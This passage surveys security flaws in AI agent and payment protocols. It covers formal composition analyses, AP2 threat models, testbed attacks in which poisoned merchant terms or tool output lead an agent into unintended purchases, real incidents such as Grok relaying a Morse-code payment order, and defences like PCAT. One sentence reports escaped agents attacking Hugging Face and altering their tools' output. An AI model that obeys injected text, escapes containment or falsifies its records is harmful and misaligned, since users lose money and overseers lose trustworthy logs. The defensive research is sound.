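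This problem is older than AI agents. Zheng and Zhang (2026), in *AgentRFC*, cite a 2009 paper by Cortier and Delaune which showed that protocols can each be secure alone and lose their security when combined. Zheng and Zhang call the missing property composition safety, and describe three ways in which agent systems lack it:

- **Cascade.** One protocol lets hostile content through, and another acts on it, for example by giving an agent more authority.
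- **Chained servers.** A client connects to one server, which quietly forwards requests to another. The client ends up trusting a server it has never checked.
- **Consent bypass.** One protocol requires the user's consent for an action, but the same request can travel through a protocol that doesn't.

*Securing Agentic AI* (2026) explains that when a task passes through a series of agents, A2A doesn't carry identity from one handover to the next, so each agent knows only its immediate caller. Every agent may have permission for its own step, while the steps together do something that nobody authorized.

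AP2 also depends on checks made elsewhere. Its specification describes AP2 as a security feature within a commerce protocol, which handles catalogs and changes to the checkout. Louck and colleagues point out that, as a result, no mandate can limit the shopping agent's lookup of the user's payment methods in the purchase flow they tested, because that lookup happens before a cart exists.

### Modeling five protocols, alone and combined

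In *Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched systematically for such failures. They studied MCP, A2A and three other protocols: the Agent Network Protocol (ANP), which gives agents verifiable identities; the Agent Communication Protocol, which manages agents' life cycles; and the Agent Client Protocol, which connects code editors to coding agents. They did not study AP2 or x402.

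Their method, AgentThread, has four steps:

1. Extract the security rules from each protocol's documents, and record whether each rule is mandatory, recommended or missing.
2. Translate the protocol into TLA⁺, a language that describes a system as a set of states and permitted steps.
3. Run a model checker on sequences of up to 12 operations to find any that break a security property.
4. Where possible, repeat the failing sequence on real software.

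One property limits delegation. If C(A) is the set of things agent A may do, and D(A, B) is the set A allows agent B to do on its behalf, then

D(A, B) ⊆ C(A)

so A can't give away authority it doesn't have. The checker found a sequence in A2A that breaks this rule. A2A's specification doesn't contain the rule, so the researchers class the result as a design gap. They reserve "non-conformance" for breaches of a protocol's own mandatory rules, such as MCP's requirement that servers sanitize tool output, which its software kit did not enforce.

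The study checked 11 properties in each of the five protocols. Of the 55 combinations, 35 failed, 10 passed, and 10 did not apply or were outside the study's scope. No protocol passed every check.

Next, they modeled eight combinations, including two that join a protocol to itself. Each model contains a bridge (the software that carries information across the boundary) and a list of what the bridge may read, change or do. In total, 30 of 43 security properties failed.

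| Combination | Properties that failed | Example of a failure | Tested in software? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP and A2A | 7 of 9 | Tool output leads to excessive authority for an agent | No |
| Two MCP servers in a chain | 5 of 7 | The client trusts a server hidden behind another | Yes |
| MCP and Agent Communication Protocol | 3 of 4 | A request avoids a consent check | No |
| A2A and Agent Communication Protocol | 3 of 5 | The protocols define authority differently | No |
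| Two A2A systems | 2 of 4 | Delegated authority grows as it crosses the boundary | No |
| MCP and Agent Client Protocol | 4 of 6 | Tool output leads to an action on the user's computer | Yes |
| ANP and MCP | 3 of 4 | A party with a verified identity delivers hostile content | No |
| ANP and A2A | 3 of 4 | Verified identity places no limit on delegation | No |

In the MCP and A2A model, unsanitized output from an MCP tool reaches the software that coordinates a group of A2A agents. The coordinator then gives one of those agents more authority than it was originally granted. Neither protocol's records cover the whole path, because the bridge between the protocols belongs to neither.

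The overall failure rate of 70% is a poor guide to how often real systems fail. It depends partly on which properties the researchers chose. Of the 43 properties, 31 concern whether combining the protocols opens a path for an attack, and 12 concern whether the bridge behaves properly, for instance by not inventing a login. If all 12 held, as they were meant to, 30 of the 31 attack paths were open. Each failure shows that the protocols allow an unsafe path, but the developer of a particular bridge may have closed it.

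### What the software tests confirmed

Zheng and colleagues ran 80 tests, but only nine involved a combination of protocols. Four covered chained MCP servers. The other five covered MCP with the Agent Client Protocol, and four of those inspected the code without running an attack. The researchers only modeled the remaining six combinations, including MCP with A2A, the paper's main case study.

Tests of each protocol separately support both parts of that case. MCP's SDK passed on all five hostile texts unchanged, and A2A's SDK did not enforce the delegation limit. Someone who connected the two without adding a check would probably reproduce the failure.

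It is unclear how many of the 35 single-protocol failures were confirmed in software. The paper's main results count 12, while its summary of the tests lists 20. Most of the difference comes from the Agent Client Protocol, which has six confirmed failures in one count and none in the other. All the tests predate MCP's July 2026 revision.

The researchers also tested three official MCP servers, which fetch web pages, query databases and manage code. The servers passed along every hostile text unsanitized. This shows that hostile text can reach an AI model, but not that the model will follow it. The formal models simply assume that hostile content can steer later actions. The MCP and A2A failure is therefore only partly a protocol-layer attack, because it starts with a misled model and the missing delegation limit then makes the consequences worse.

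Zheng and colleagues examined 35 security controls in four of the protocols and asked who was supposed to enforce each one. Apart from basic checks on message format and sessions, only ANP's identity check had both an assigned owner and working enforcement. No protocol assigned anyone to secure the bridge. A researcher who finds a flaw in the bridge may have nobody to report it to, since each maintainer can correctly say that its own part works as specified.

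*A2ABreak* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about A2A alone. It identifies 11 vulnerabilities that an attacker can exploit even if developers follow the specification exactly, and attributes them to security rules that A2A leaves to developers. It names the combination of A2A and MCP as a subject for future work.

### A threat model for AP2

Aviv and colleagues give the most detailed analysis of how AP2 depends on the systems around it. They divide a purchase under version 0.2 into five phases: preparing keys and identities, assembling the order, authorizing the mandates, verifying and using them, and keeping records.

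The risks depend on how a company deploys AP2, which the protocol largely leaves open. Aviv and colleagues distinguish five architectures:

- one shopping agent and one merchant agent, as in Google's samples for purchases with the user present
- the same two agents, each with its own MCP server
- a shopping agent and a merchant agent that each consist of several smaller agents
- a marketplace that represents many sellers under one identity
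- a shopping agent and a merchant agent that share an MCP server

An analysis of who might attack each architecture, through which part of the system, with what access and for what purpose, identified 48 threats in five families. Ten manipulate the content or meaning of an order, nine misuse someone's authority, 13 corrupt software or sources of trust, nine break the link between an approval and the transaction, and seven hide who was responsible.

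Eight of the 48 score high in at least one architecture. The score is

S = 0.97 × (B + G) / 2

where B is a standard severity rating from 0 to 10, and G is the sum of ten factors specific to AI agents, such as autonomy and tool use, each worth 0, 0.5 or 1. The multiplier 0.97 reflects that the attacks are demonstrations rather than real incidents. A score of at least 7 counts as high. Poisoning the information behind an order has B = 8.3 and G = 6.5, which gives 7.2.

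This formula gives higher scores to attacks that exploit an agent's particular features. Reusing a signed mandate has a higher standard severity, 8.9, but scores only 6.3 with a single agent and 6.7 with several. An attack with the maximum severity of 10 and none of the agent factors would score 4.9. The eight high-rated threats are therefore not necessarily the most dangerous attacks on AP2. Eight outside raters matched the original severity levels in 111 of 120 cases, but this shows only that people can apply the formula consistently.

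Only two of the eight depend on how a model behaves, according to the researchers' own labels.

| High-rated threat | What goes wrong | Depends on a model? |
|---|---|---|
| Context poisoning before signing | Hostile text shapes the order | Yes |
| Prompt drift in a sub-agent | An update changes the instructions of an agent inside a larger one | Yes |
| Manipulated tool arguments | A tool supplies values that distort the mandate | Not necessarily |
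| Caller role confusion | A shared service accepts a request from a party in the wrong role | No |
| A2A extension downgrade | The agent accepts a connection that uses an older version of AP2 | No |
| Cross-server tool confusion | A request goes to the wrong server because of a similar tool name | No |
| Poisoned risk data | Payment companies trust unsigned fraud information from the buyer's agent | No |
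| Failed separation of merchants | A shared payment service gives one merchant access to another's data | No |

Prompt drift doesn't require an attacker to mislead the model, since the model follows instructions that the developer changed. Whether the attacker must mislead a model is least clear for manipulated tool arguments. Ordinary code can copy the distorted values into a mandate, but Aviv and colleagues group this threat with context poisoning, and in their demonstration a model also had to accept the result.

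### A $50 limit that became $80

That demonstration shows how valid signatures can authorize a purchase the user did not intend. A user asks a shopping agent to buy a camera for no more than $50 and then leaves it to act alone. A smaller agent within it compares the proposed mandates with the user's request. This checker used to raise an alert whenever a mandate exceeded the limit, but an update now lets it accept exceptions that seem justified.

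A dishonest merchant supplies the justification by stating in its terms that a $50 purchase may need authorization for up to $80 and that the payee will be decided at checkout. Its pricing tool returns a range of $50 to $80 but no payee. Ordinary code copies the range into the open Payment Mandate and, with no payee to copy, leaves out the list of allowed payees. The checking agent accepts the merchant's explanation and raises no alert.

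The user then sees a request to buy a camera expected to cost $50. The screen shows the $80 maximum and the missing payee limit, but presents them as flexibility for the checkout. The user approves. The merchant later charges $80 for the same camera, and the agent signs the closed mandates. All the signatures are valid, and the price is within the signed limit, so AP2's checks pass.

The user approved a mandate that allowed $80, so this is partly a failure of informed consent. AP2 can prove that the user approved the mandate, but not that they understood why the limit had changed. The attack requires the weakened alert rule, the merchant's misleading terms and the distorted tool result. It shows that such a sequence is possible, but not how often a model or a user would go along with it.

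### Joined flaws that bypass the model

Another demonstration by Aviv and colleagues combines two flaws without misleading a model. A camera store and its competitor use the same payments platform, where shopping agents, merchant agents and the Credential Provider share a layer of MCP tools. The competitor runs a tool with a name similar to that of the platform's pricing tool, and the software sends it some of the store's requests. The tool returns correct prices, so nobody notices that the competitor is learning the details of live transactions.

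The competitor can then use those details to request operations meant only for certain AP2 roles. AP2 records roles in signed documents, but the MCP requests don't include them. The Credential Provider treats any caller on a known connection as having the right role, even though the connection proves only that the caller belongs on the platform.

The attack needs both flaws. The similar name leaks information but gives the competitor no authority, and a request in the wrong role achieves little without the details of a live transaction. The platform's records would not identify the competitor, because they show only the platform's own identity.

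The downgrade attack also crosses a boundary between protocols. An attacker interferes while the shopping agent looks for a merchant over A2A, and the agent accepts a near-match for the AP2 extension it expects. The connection then uses version 0.1, which lacks the newer protections against reused mandates. Later signature checks still succeed because they don't detect that the agent agreed to weaker rules.

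The other two demonstrations each involve a single flaw. In one, a merchant gets payment credentials belonging to a rival's customer because the Credential Provider doesn't separate the merchants it serves. In the other, a fraudster with a stolen card number runs a shopping agent that reports a low fraud risk and claims an extra identity check has already taken place. The payment companies trust the unsigned report and skip the check.

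Aviv and colleagues got these results on a testbed they built, so the results show what can go wrong if a deployment has the same weaknesses. The researchers trace the unsigned risk data to Google's reference code, which makes that flaw more likely to spread to real products. They did not measure what card networks or banks would do, and a bank's own fraud checks might still stop a stolen card.

### From a false listing to a redirected payment

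Louck combined three CoralOS flaws in one run. A false marketplace listing gave an agent misleading instructions, an exposed secret gave the attacker access to the agent's session, and a malicious remote server supplied the attacker's address for the payment. Only the listing's effect depends on whether the model follows the instructions.

Louck reports that the run achieved "financial theft", but no transfer took place on the blockchain, so the run showed only that the three flaws can occur together. Louck also reports a 100% success rate for the chain, which can't hold for every model if success includes the agent obeying the listing.

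These flaws depend on one another less than the flaws in the camera purchase do. An attacker can exploit the payment flaw without a false listing or a stolen secret, so preventing either of those would not protect the payment. Someone who runs the remote server could attempt the redirection without the other two kinds of access that the full chain requires.

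## Why marketplaces and payment systems are targeted, and attacks seen so far

Diverting the payment for one weather reading gains a thief one cent, and the average x402 payment in Ling and colleagues' count was about 32 cents. To make a worthwhile profit, an attacker has to repeat the theft many times or reach something more valuable, such as a wallet's entire balance or a company's data. Attackers can do both through registries, facilitators and credential stores.

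### What attackers stand to gain

An attacker can exploit a missing check in a registry or payment system no matter which model the victim uses, whereas Louck's poisoned marketplace entry never worked on some models. Attackers therefore have good reason to look for missing checks, although none of the thefts described below shows that an attacker chose a target for that reason.

There is better evidence that shared services attract attackers. The cryptocurrency research firm Four Pillars points to x402's facilitators, each of which may serve many independent merchants. Attackers have already exploited shared services elsewhere. In August 2025, they stole tokens from a single AI chatbot supplier, putting the data of more than 700 organizations at risk.

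The code is also new. x402 and AP2 date from 2025, so neither has been through the decades of fraud and repair that shaped card payments. Every facilitator that Wang and colleagues tested broke at least one of their rules, and V12 found 25 flaws in x402's software kits. Developers often rewrite new products, and a rewrite can accidentally remove a protection, as happened at Bankr, a cryptocurrency service, before the theft from Grok's wallet in May 2026.

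The Hacker News points out that no person has to approve each x402 payment. An unattended agent may repeat the same bad purchase until it reaches a limit or runs out of money, because no one is there to notice a strange price and stop it.

Attackers can also use stolen credentials without being noticed. Krebs on Security (2025) cites Joshua Wright of the security company Counter Hack, who coined the term "authorization sprawl" for attackers' use of legitimate access tokens to move from one system to another. Such attacks often escape detection because the attacker stays within the access the user already has. Wright was describing attacks on ordinary company accounts, but an agent's tokens have the same weakness, and an agent's normal activity may be harder to recognize than a person's.

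The main reason to doubt that x402 is already a major target is that little money passes through it. Ling and colleagues' highest estimate of what reached independent parties in nine months was $20.3 million. A capable thief can earn more by robbing a cryptocurrency company directly, so attackers will probably have limited incentive to study facilitators until larger sums pass through them.

### Why stablecoin payments are hard to reverse

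When someone pays by card, the bank that issued the card sets aside part of the customer's funds or credit before the merchant collects payment. Card network rules then give the merchant some certainty of payment. If something goes wrong, the merchant can cancel the authorization, or the customer can dispute the charge and recover the money through a chargeback. The network can also penalize a dishonest merchant.

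x402 has no issuer, and a facilitator's approval neither reserves money nor guarantees payment. Four Pillars argues that card networks pay for such guarantees with issuers' capital and risk-management staff, and charge merchants and customers for them. In x402, the losses fall on merchants and facilitators instead. A buyer whose payment settles at a thief's address has no issuer to ask for a refund.

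A chargeback can undo a fraudulent card sale after the merchant has received the money, but a stablecoin thief can exchange the money and move it to another blockchain before anyone complains. Recovery then depends on finding the thief, persuading them to return the money, or getting help from the police or an exchange. But irreversible payments also protect honest sellers from losing their money to a false complaint after they have delivered.

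Four Pillars proposes that competing operators take responsibility for payments made through x402. An operator would settle each payment before the seller starts work and refund the buyer if the seller fails to deliver. The operator would record individual payments in its own ledger, where it could reverse them, and use the blockchain only to settle final balances with other operators.

This would restore much of a card's protection, but it would also bring back an intermediary that needs capital and charges for its risk. Four Pillars accepts that the blockchain would become little more than a shared settlement ledger. It says Coinbase and other companies already combine wallets, payments and discovery, but do not yet guarantee payments or absorb losses. The firm discloses that it and its authors may hold investments in the projects they discuss.

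In a report released on 22 September 2026, NatWest, Bank of America, ING, Capital One, Commonwealth Bank of Australia and New Zealand's ASB Bank warned that shopping by AI agents was advancing faster than industry standards and consumer protections. They wrote that customers "are not sure whether they will be protected" or whom to contact when something goes wrong (reported in The Express Tribune, *Int'l banks warn AI shopping bots raise scam, fraud and data-privacy risks*, 2026).

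One risk they identified is that an agent might steer its user toward a payment method with weaker protections. The buyer could then lose the right to dispute a charge without choosing to. Another is that agents might ask for card details and type them directly into websites. The banks want companies to disclose when an agent takes part in a transaction, and they plan to discuss this and other proposals with policymakers.

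The banks have a commercial interest, since they issue cards and compete with other ways to pay. Their report covers possible harm, much of it from scams and mistaken purchases, and is not evidence that attackers are targeting agent protocols. The number of people exposed is growing from a low base. The British retailer John Lewis said in September that 2.5% of searches came from AI agents, up from 0.3% a year earlier.

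### What the records settle in a dispute

A refund also depends on what the customer can prove. Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026), by Aashis Luitel, gives the example of a user who tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it, and the agent buys it anyway. The retailer's records show an order through the user's account, the agent provider's records show the instruction not to buy, and the payment service's records show the charge. All three records may be accurate, but none links the charge to the task.

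The shirt order goes through because the retailer sees only a valid access token, which the user may have approved weeks earlier. The instruction not to buy stays with the agent's provider, so the retailer doesn't see it. Luitel argues that a reliable system needs a verifiable link between the user's account, the agent and the task, with limits specific to that task. The system must also check each action before it happens, connect the records of different companies and reveal any later changes to those records.

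AP2 provides several of these, since its mandates and receipts record the limits the user signed and the checkout each payment was for. If the shirt retailer enforced AP2, it would reject an order without a valid Checkout Mandate, so the article's headline goes too far in calling Google's system "no help" when an agent buys something the user didn't approve.

Other disputes would remain unsettled. In the camera purchase that Aviv and colleagues tested, the records prove that the user approved a maximum of $80, but not that the user understood why it had risen from $50. If a thief's address replaces the merchant's in an x402 payment, the signature proves that the wallet authorized a payment to that address, but not who owns the address. Because the signatures are valid in both cases, the buyer would have to show that a genuine record is misleading, which is much harder than exposing a forgery.

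US Senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act on 21 July 2026. It would generally require agents that act for users to keep real-time records of their actions. It would also direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology to identify or develop standards for proving that a user delegated authority. Luitel notes that the bill doesn't expressly require evidence linking different companies' records from start to finish.

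### Who compensates the user

Even a customer who can prove the agent's mistake may recover little. Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues report in *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) that OpenAI's and Anthropic's 2025 business terms cap liability at twelve months of fees, with some exceptions. Under such a cap, a company that pays $1,200 a year could recover at most $1,200 if its agent lost $50,000.

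The customer may also depend on logs that the provider holds, and agents can make those logs unreliable. Hua and colleagues cite an investigation into an attack on the AI platform Hugging Face by OpenAI agents that had escaped containment. The investigators found that agents had altered their tools' output in about 7% of the transcripts they reviewed.

Hua and colleagues propose that providers back specific promises with money. Each promise has a rule, written φ(T; θ), and a payout p. T is the record of the agent's actions, and θ contains settings such as a list of approved merchants or a limit per payment. The scheme works as follows:

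1. The provider publishes a fingerprint of the rule and its settings on a blockchain, and deposits at least p in escrow.
2. As the agent works, software records each tool call and sends the user a signed hash of the record so far.
3. A user who finds a violation files a claim and posts a bond, which discourages false claims.
4. The provider has three days to submit the full record. An independent verifier checks it against the hashes and applies the rule.
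5. If the agent broke the rule, the escrow pays the user p and returns the bond. The user also wins if the provider submits nothing or has changed the record.

In tests on three sets of agent tasks, the system detected a violation in 63.6% of the runs that contained one. It missed many of the others because the agent's software recorded permissions only in ordinary conversation. When the researchers changed the software to record this information in a structured form, detection rose to 79.8% and the false-positive rate rose from 6.7% to 7.4%.

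The scheme is better suited to misbehaving agents than to agents deceived by an attacker at the protocol layer. A rule against unapproved merchants would cover a payment to an obviously wrong payee, but not necessarily one that names the right merchant and uses a thief's address, because the record would contain an approved name. The design also assumes that the records of tool calls and their results are accurate, and it excludes attacks on the recording system.

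### Attacks reported so far

The incidents below caused real financial losses or exposed real data. The last is an ordinary theft from companies that work on AI agents.

| Date | Target | Reported loss | What failed | Did it need to mislead a model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Customers of Salesloft Drift | Data; more than 700 organizations potentially affected | Storage of access tokens | No |
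| September 2025 | Users of a false Postmark package | An unknown number of emails | Control of names and updates in a package registry | No |
| October 2025 | 402bridge users | 17,693 USDC | Protection of an administrator's key; standing token approvals | No |
| May 2026 | Grok's Bankr wallet | About $150,000 to $200,000, mostly returned | Wallet permissions and the source of payment orders | Yes, in part |
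| September 2026 | Fetch.ai, NuNet and SingularityNET | About $2.25 million | Security of company systems and wallets | No sign of it |

### Stolen tokens from Salesloft Drift

Drift is an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites and connect to their customer records. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how an attacker used Drift's OAuth tokens to export data from many companies' Salesforce accounts between 8 August and at least 18 August 2025. The attacker then searched the data for passwords and cloud access keys, which could give access to other systems.

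Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organizations. Krebs on Security reported that, besides Salesforce tokens, the attackers had taken valid tokens for hundreds of other online services that customers could connect to Salesloft, including Slack, Microsoft Azure and OpenAI. Google confirmed that the attackers had read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts.

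Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's active tokens on 20 August. Salesloft later confirmed that intruders had been in its development platform between March and June and had stolen the tokens, according to the law firm McDermott's *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*. The attacker deleted some traces of its searches at Salesforce, but the logs survived. Larsen and colleagues advised customers to look for unusual activity by the account that Drift used, because the attacker's requests came through that legitimate connection.

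The stolen tokens were bearer credentials, which work for anyone who holds them, and one supplier held them for many customers. The attacker did not need to mislead the chatbot, and Google found no flaw in Salesforce's core platform. The theft is strong evidence that a store of agents' credentials is worth attacking, but weak evidence of a special interest in AI, because an attacker could have done the same to a supplier of ordinary business software.

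### The false Postmark package

The email company Postmark confirmed that someone had published a package called "postmark-mcp" in its name on npm, a public registry of JavaScript software. The package let agents send email over MCP. Its early versions worked normally, but version 1.0.16 secretly sent a copy of each email to an outside server.

Postmark says the publisher built trust over 15 versions. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) dates the upload to 15 September 2025 and the malicious version to 17 September, which would make that period only two days. The publisher had copied the code of a legitimate GitHub project with the same name, according to SC Media's *Open-source MCP server package caught stealing emails*. The name was available on npm because Postmark had not yet published its own MCP server there.

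In this protocol-layer attack, the model gave the email tool the correct recipient, and the tool sent the email to that person and to a hidden recipient. The theft combined two of the registry problems described earlier, a squatted name and a later change to an approved tool.

The number of victims is uncertain. The package had about 1,500 downloads a week, but some of the people who downloaded it may never have used it to send email. Koi Security, which discovered the package, wrote of "thousands upon thousands of stolen emails", but this is better read as an estimate than a count.

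### Standing approvals at 402bridge

402bridge, a service built around x402, moves tokens between blockchains. Its users had approved a contract to take USDC from their wallets. On 27 October 2025, an attacker transferred ownership of the contract and used it to take the remaining approved USDC from more than 200 wallets, according to the cryptocurrency news site ForkLog's *402bridge loses over 17,000 USDC* (2025). The average loss was less than $90 per user. The attacker then converted the money to another cryptocurrency and moved it to a different network.

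The 402bridge team traced the theft to a leaked administrator's private key, which it had stored on a server connected to the internet. The leak also compromised more than a dozen of the team's own wallets. GoPlus, a blockchain security company, blamed excessive approvals by users. The two explanations are compatible, because the key gave the attacker control of the contract and the approvals gave the contract access to users' money. Another security company, SlowMist, suggested that an insider may have been responsible.

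ForkLog calls this the first public theft linked to x402. The theft involved a service that used x402, but the attacker didn't exploit a flaw in the protocol itself. x402's usual ERC-3009 authorization would not have given the contract ongoing permission to withdraw more funds. ForkLog describes users who approved transactions through a website, so the victims may not have included any AI agents.

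### Grok and Bankrbot

Bankrbot is a payment bot that carries out transfers requested in posts on X. Bankr creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with it, including the account of Grok, xAI's chatbot. Whoever controls the X account controls the wallet. On 4 May 2026, an X user obtained 3 billion DRB tokens from Grok's wallet, as recorded in *Incident 1556* of the AI Incident Database.

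The attacker first sent the wallet a Bankr membership token. The token unlocked Bankr's full transfer functions for the wallet, according to BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet*. The attacker then posted a payment instruction in Morse code. Grok reportedly translated it in a public reply that tagged Bankrbot, and Bankrbot treated the reply as an order to pay. The attacker has deleted the Morse code message, so its exact content is unconfirmed.

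The attack was partly semantic, because it would have failed if the model had declined to translate the message or tag the bot. The software also failed in two ways. An outsider could expand the wallet's permissions by giving it a token, and Bankrbot accepted public text from another AI system as authority to spend. CryptoSlate's *Grok's crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* lists approved recipients, spending limits and human confirmation as controls that could have changed the outcome.

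To prevent this kind of attack, an earlier version of Bankr's agent ignored Grok's replies, but the developers left that protection out when they rewrote the agent. They have since added a stronger block. Bankr now also lets account owners turn off payments triggered by replies on X.

Estimates of the loss range from about $150,000 to $200,000. The attacker returned about 80% of the money, and the rest remained in dispute. A group representing DRB holders said the attacker had offered to return the money only after the community obtained his personal details. The recovery therefore seems to have depended on identifying him, and might not have happened if he had stayed anonymous.

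### Thefts from agent companies and untested flaws

In September 2026, one attacker stole about $2.25 million from three cryptocurrency projects, Fetch.ai, NuNet and SingularityNET. White reports in *Single attacker steals $2.25 million from three crypto projects* that the money came from 16 wallets and included almost $290,000 from a payroll contract. Security researchers concluded that the attacker had significant access to all three companies' systems.

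Fetch.ai also makes uAgents, the framework in which Louck had reported eight flaws two months earlier. White doesn't connect the theft to those flaws or to any agent protocol. It appears to be an ordinary theft from companies whose products happen to involve agents, and counting it as a protocol-layer attack would greatly inflate the losses from such attacks.

Some serious flaws are known but have no reported attacks. As of 23 October 2026, neither V12 nor the x402 Foundation had publicly reported any use of the three critical flaws that V12 described. Unit 42 had also not seen agent session smuggling used in a real attack.

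The lack of reports is stronger evidence that a flaw hasn't been exploited when an attack would be easy to notice. If a server took a wallet's full balance, the owner would almost certainly notice. If a buyer passed off a token approval as a payment, the seller would deliver without being paid, and might not notice unless it compared its deliveries with its settlements. Small overcharges by a dishonest seller would be even harder to spot, because each would look like a normal purchase.

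Attackers are known to target credentials, software packages and wallets. The study of model routers by Liu, Shou and colleagues adds direct evidence, including one theft from a wallet. The evidence for false registry replies, payee substitution in an agent's escrow and replayed AP2 mandates comes from code reviews and researchers' tests, so interest in these attacks is inferred from what attackers could gain.

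The evidence about facilitators is less clear. Wang and colleagues found Solana accounts that were closed quickly, which may point to abuse, but the blockchain doesn't record why someone closed an account.

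## Defences, their measured effect and how fixes reach users

Developers already know how to fix most of the flaws in registries, wallets, credentials and payment records. It is harder to put each fix where the check is missing, because a control that fixes one flaw usually leaves the others in place. For example, signing a registry entry doesn't prevent an attacker from using a stolen token.

| Failure | Control that removes it | What the control relies on |
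|---|---|---|
| A false or altered registry entry | The registry signs each reply, and the client verifies the signature | The client knows the registry's real key, and nobody has stolen it |
| A substituted payment address | The software accepts an address only if a verified identity has authorized it | Someone has verified the identity, and the software can look it up |
| A stolen or leaked credential | The service accepts the credential only with a signature from the client's own key | The thief did not take the key as well |
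| Two uses of one payment, token or budget | The server checks and updates the record in a single step | Every copy of the server uses the same record |
| An excessive payment by a misled or faulty agent | The wallet applies limits in ordinary code that the model cannot change | The limits cover the total as well as each payment |

A dishonest seller can still get past all five controls by signing its own listing, proving its identity and charging less than the wallet's limit for worthless data. Defences against misleading text, such as the cart checks that Louck and colleagues built for AP2, address part of this problem.

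### Tokens that work for only one client

A client-bound token contains a reference to the client's public key. With each request, the client signs a short proof with its private key, and the service rejects the token if the proof is missing or comes from another key. A token copied from a log file is therefore useless by itself. OAuth has had a standard for this, DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession), since 2023. Louck and colleagues point out that such general standards leave each deployer to decide where a token is valid and whether a client can reuse it. Their own token for AP2 settles both questions, because only one payment service provider can redeem it, and only once, for one cart.

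Binding tokens to signing keys might have limited the Salesloft Drift theft, in which intruders exported data from many companies using only copied tokens. But the intruders had been inside Salesloft's development platform for months, and could have taken the keys too if they had been stored beside the tokens. Binding therefore helps most when a company keeps the keys somewhere else.

The service must also require the proof. *SD-JWT VC* (2026), a draft standard from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), covers digital credentials in the format that AP2 uses for its mandates, and it lets each verifier choose whether to enforce key binding. AP2's sample credentials provider doesn't enforce it, so it accepts a valid mandate from any agent that presents one.

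On 15 September 2026, the US standards institute NIST published final guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens (NIST, 2026). *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems* (Jadhav, 2026) reports that they cover how to issue, verify and revoke tokens, including tokens for software interfaces. Both versions of AP2's sample code omit the revocation check, among others. The guidelines address federal agencies and their cloud providers, so developers who publish MCP servers don't have to follow them.

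### PCAT, a gateway with five checks

Louck built PCAT (Protocol-level Commerce Agent Trust), a defensive gateway between agents and the services they use. It inspects web requests and replies, so an operator can add it without changing the platform's own code. It protects a service only if it is the sole route to that service, because an attacker who can reach the merchant's server directly avoids every check.

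PCAT's check on registry replies requires a signature over a hash of the reply, a timestamp and a nonce. The gateway verifies the signature before the agent sees the reply and stores nonces for 30 seconds to catch repeats. It blocks any unsigned reply from a registry on its list. In tests, it stopped the poisoned CoralOS marketplace entry and the false Almanac replies but let correctly signed replies through. An attacker who stole the registry's signing key could still pass this check. Louck suggests that publishers and registries both sign each entry, or that registries record entries in a transparency log, a public record in which a false entry would be visible.

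For payment destinations, PCAT uses decentralized identifiers (DIDs), which are identifiers linked to public keys. A request that contains a payment address must include a proof signed with the key for a DID. PCAT fetches the document that lists that DID's keys, verifies the proof, and checks that the DID may use the address. It admitted an authorized wallet and rejected six bad cases:

- a request with no DID
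- an unknown DID
- a forged proof
- a wallet that its DID had not authorized
- a revoked DID
- a proof involving a replaced key

The operator must run a resolver, software that finds and fetches these documents. Without one, PCAT logs the request and lets it through. The version Louck tested gets each document from a web domain. A look-alike company could presumably publish a valid DID on its own domain, so someone still has to establish which domain belongs to the intended seller.

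PCAT also checks the channel between the agent and the service. It rejects a request from another website to change something if the request lacks a valid token, and it rejects redirects to sites the operator has not approved. When it finds a credential in a web address, it only issues a warning. CoralOS itself would have to move the credential, because the gateway can't change how the platform builds its addresses.

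PCAT prevents double spending by combining the check and the update into one operation. Suppose a shared database stores *u* = 0 for an unused payment token, and each request changes *u* to 1 only if it is still 0. The database handles these operations one after another, so the first request succeeds and every later one fails because *u* is already 1. With a single PCAT gateway in front of Louck's copy of AP2's token store, two server processes no longer allowed any double payments. The gateway also restores a deducted amount if it fails to record the payment.

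Louck proves that double deductions cannot happen when PCAT runs as one process. When several copies run, the guarantee depends on a shared database that performs each conditional update as a single operation. If each copy kept its own record, double deductions could happen again.

The last check restricts sensitive MCP operations, such as completing a checkout or issuing a payment credential, to callers who present an identity token that the operator has registered and approved for that operation. PCAT blocked an anonymous caller and an unregistered one, and admitted a registered one. Louck describes the token as a bearer credential, so someone who copied it could pass the check unless the operator also tied it to a key. The check works only for MCP servers that agents reach over the web. A local server that exchanges data directly with a program on the same computer needs the operating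 system to protect it.

### How much PCAT stopped

Louck reports that PCAT reduced the attack success rate to zero in four of the five structural classes. That result covers only flaws in traffic visible to PCAT. For each class, the table gives the number of flaws, the number PCAT could address and the number for which Louck reports a specific test. It leaves out the CoralOS chain, which combines three flaws already in the table.

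| Class | Flaws | On PCAT's path | Tested with PCAT | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RC-1: unverified registry content | 3 | 3 | 2 | Blocked |
| RC-2: unbound payment destinations | 3 | 2 | 2 | Blocked |
| RC-3: credentials in readable channels | 4 | 1 | 1 | Warning only |
| RC-4: changes to payment state between check and action | 9 | 7 | 2 | Blocked |
| RC-5: unenforced permissions | 13 | 5 | 4 | Blocked |

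The zero for RC-5 is the most misleading, since eight of that class's 13 flaws are outside PCAT's path. Across all classes, 14 of the study's 33 entries are in places the gateway does not reach. Four are in CoralOS, with two in its calls to model providers, one in the code that loads registry files and one in its event stream. Four more are in uAgents, including its unencrypted key file and the bug that loses a wallet key. The other six are in AP2's sample code and involve certificates, file names, nonces, logs, payee limits and revoked tokens.

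Louck argues that these 14 are not gaps in PCAT's design, because each has a well-understood fix in its own part of the system. That fairly describes what a gateway can do, but an operator who installs PCAT and relies on the reported zeros would still have to fix 42% of the listed flaws by other means.

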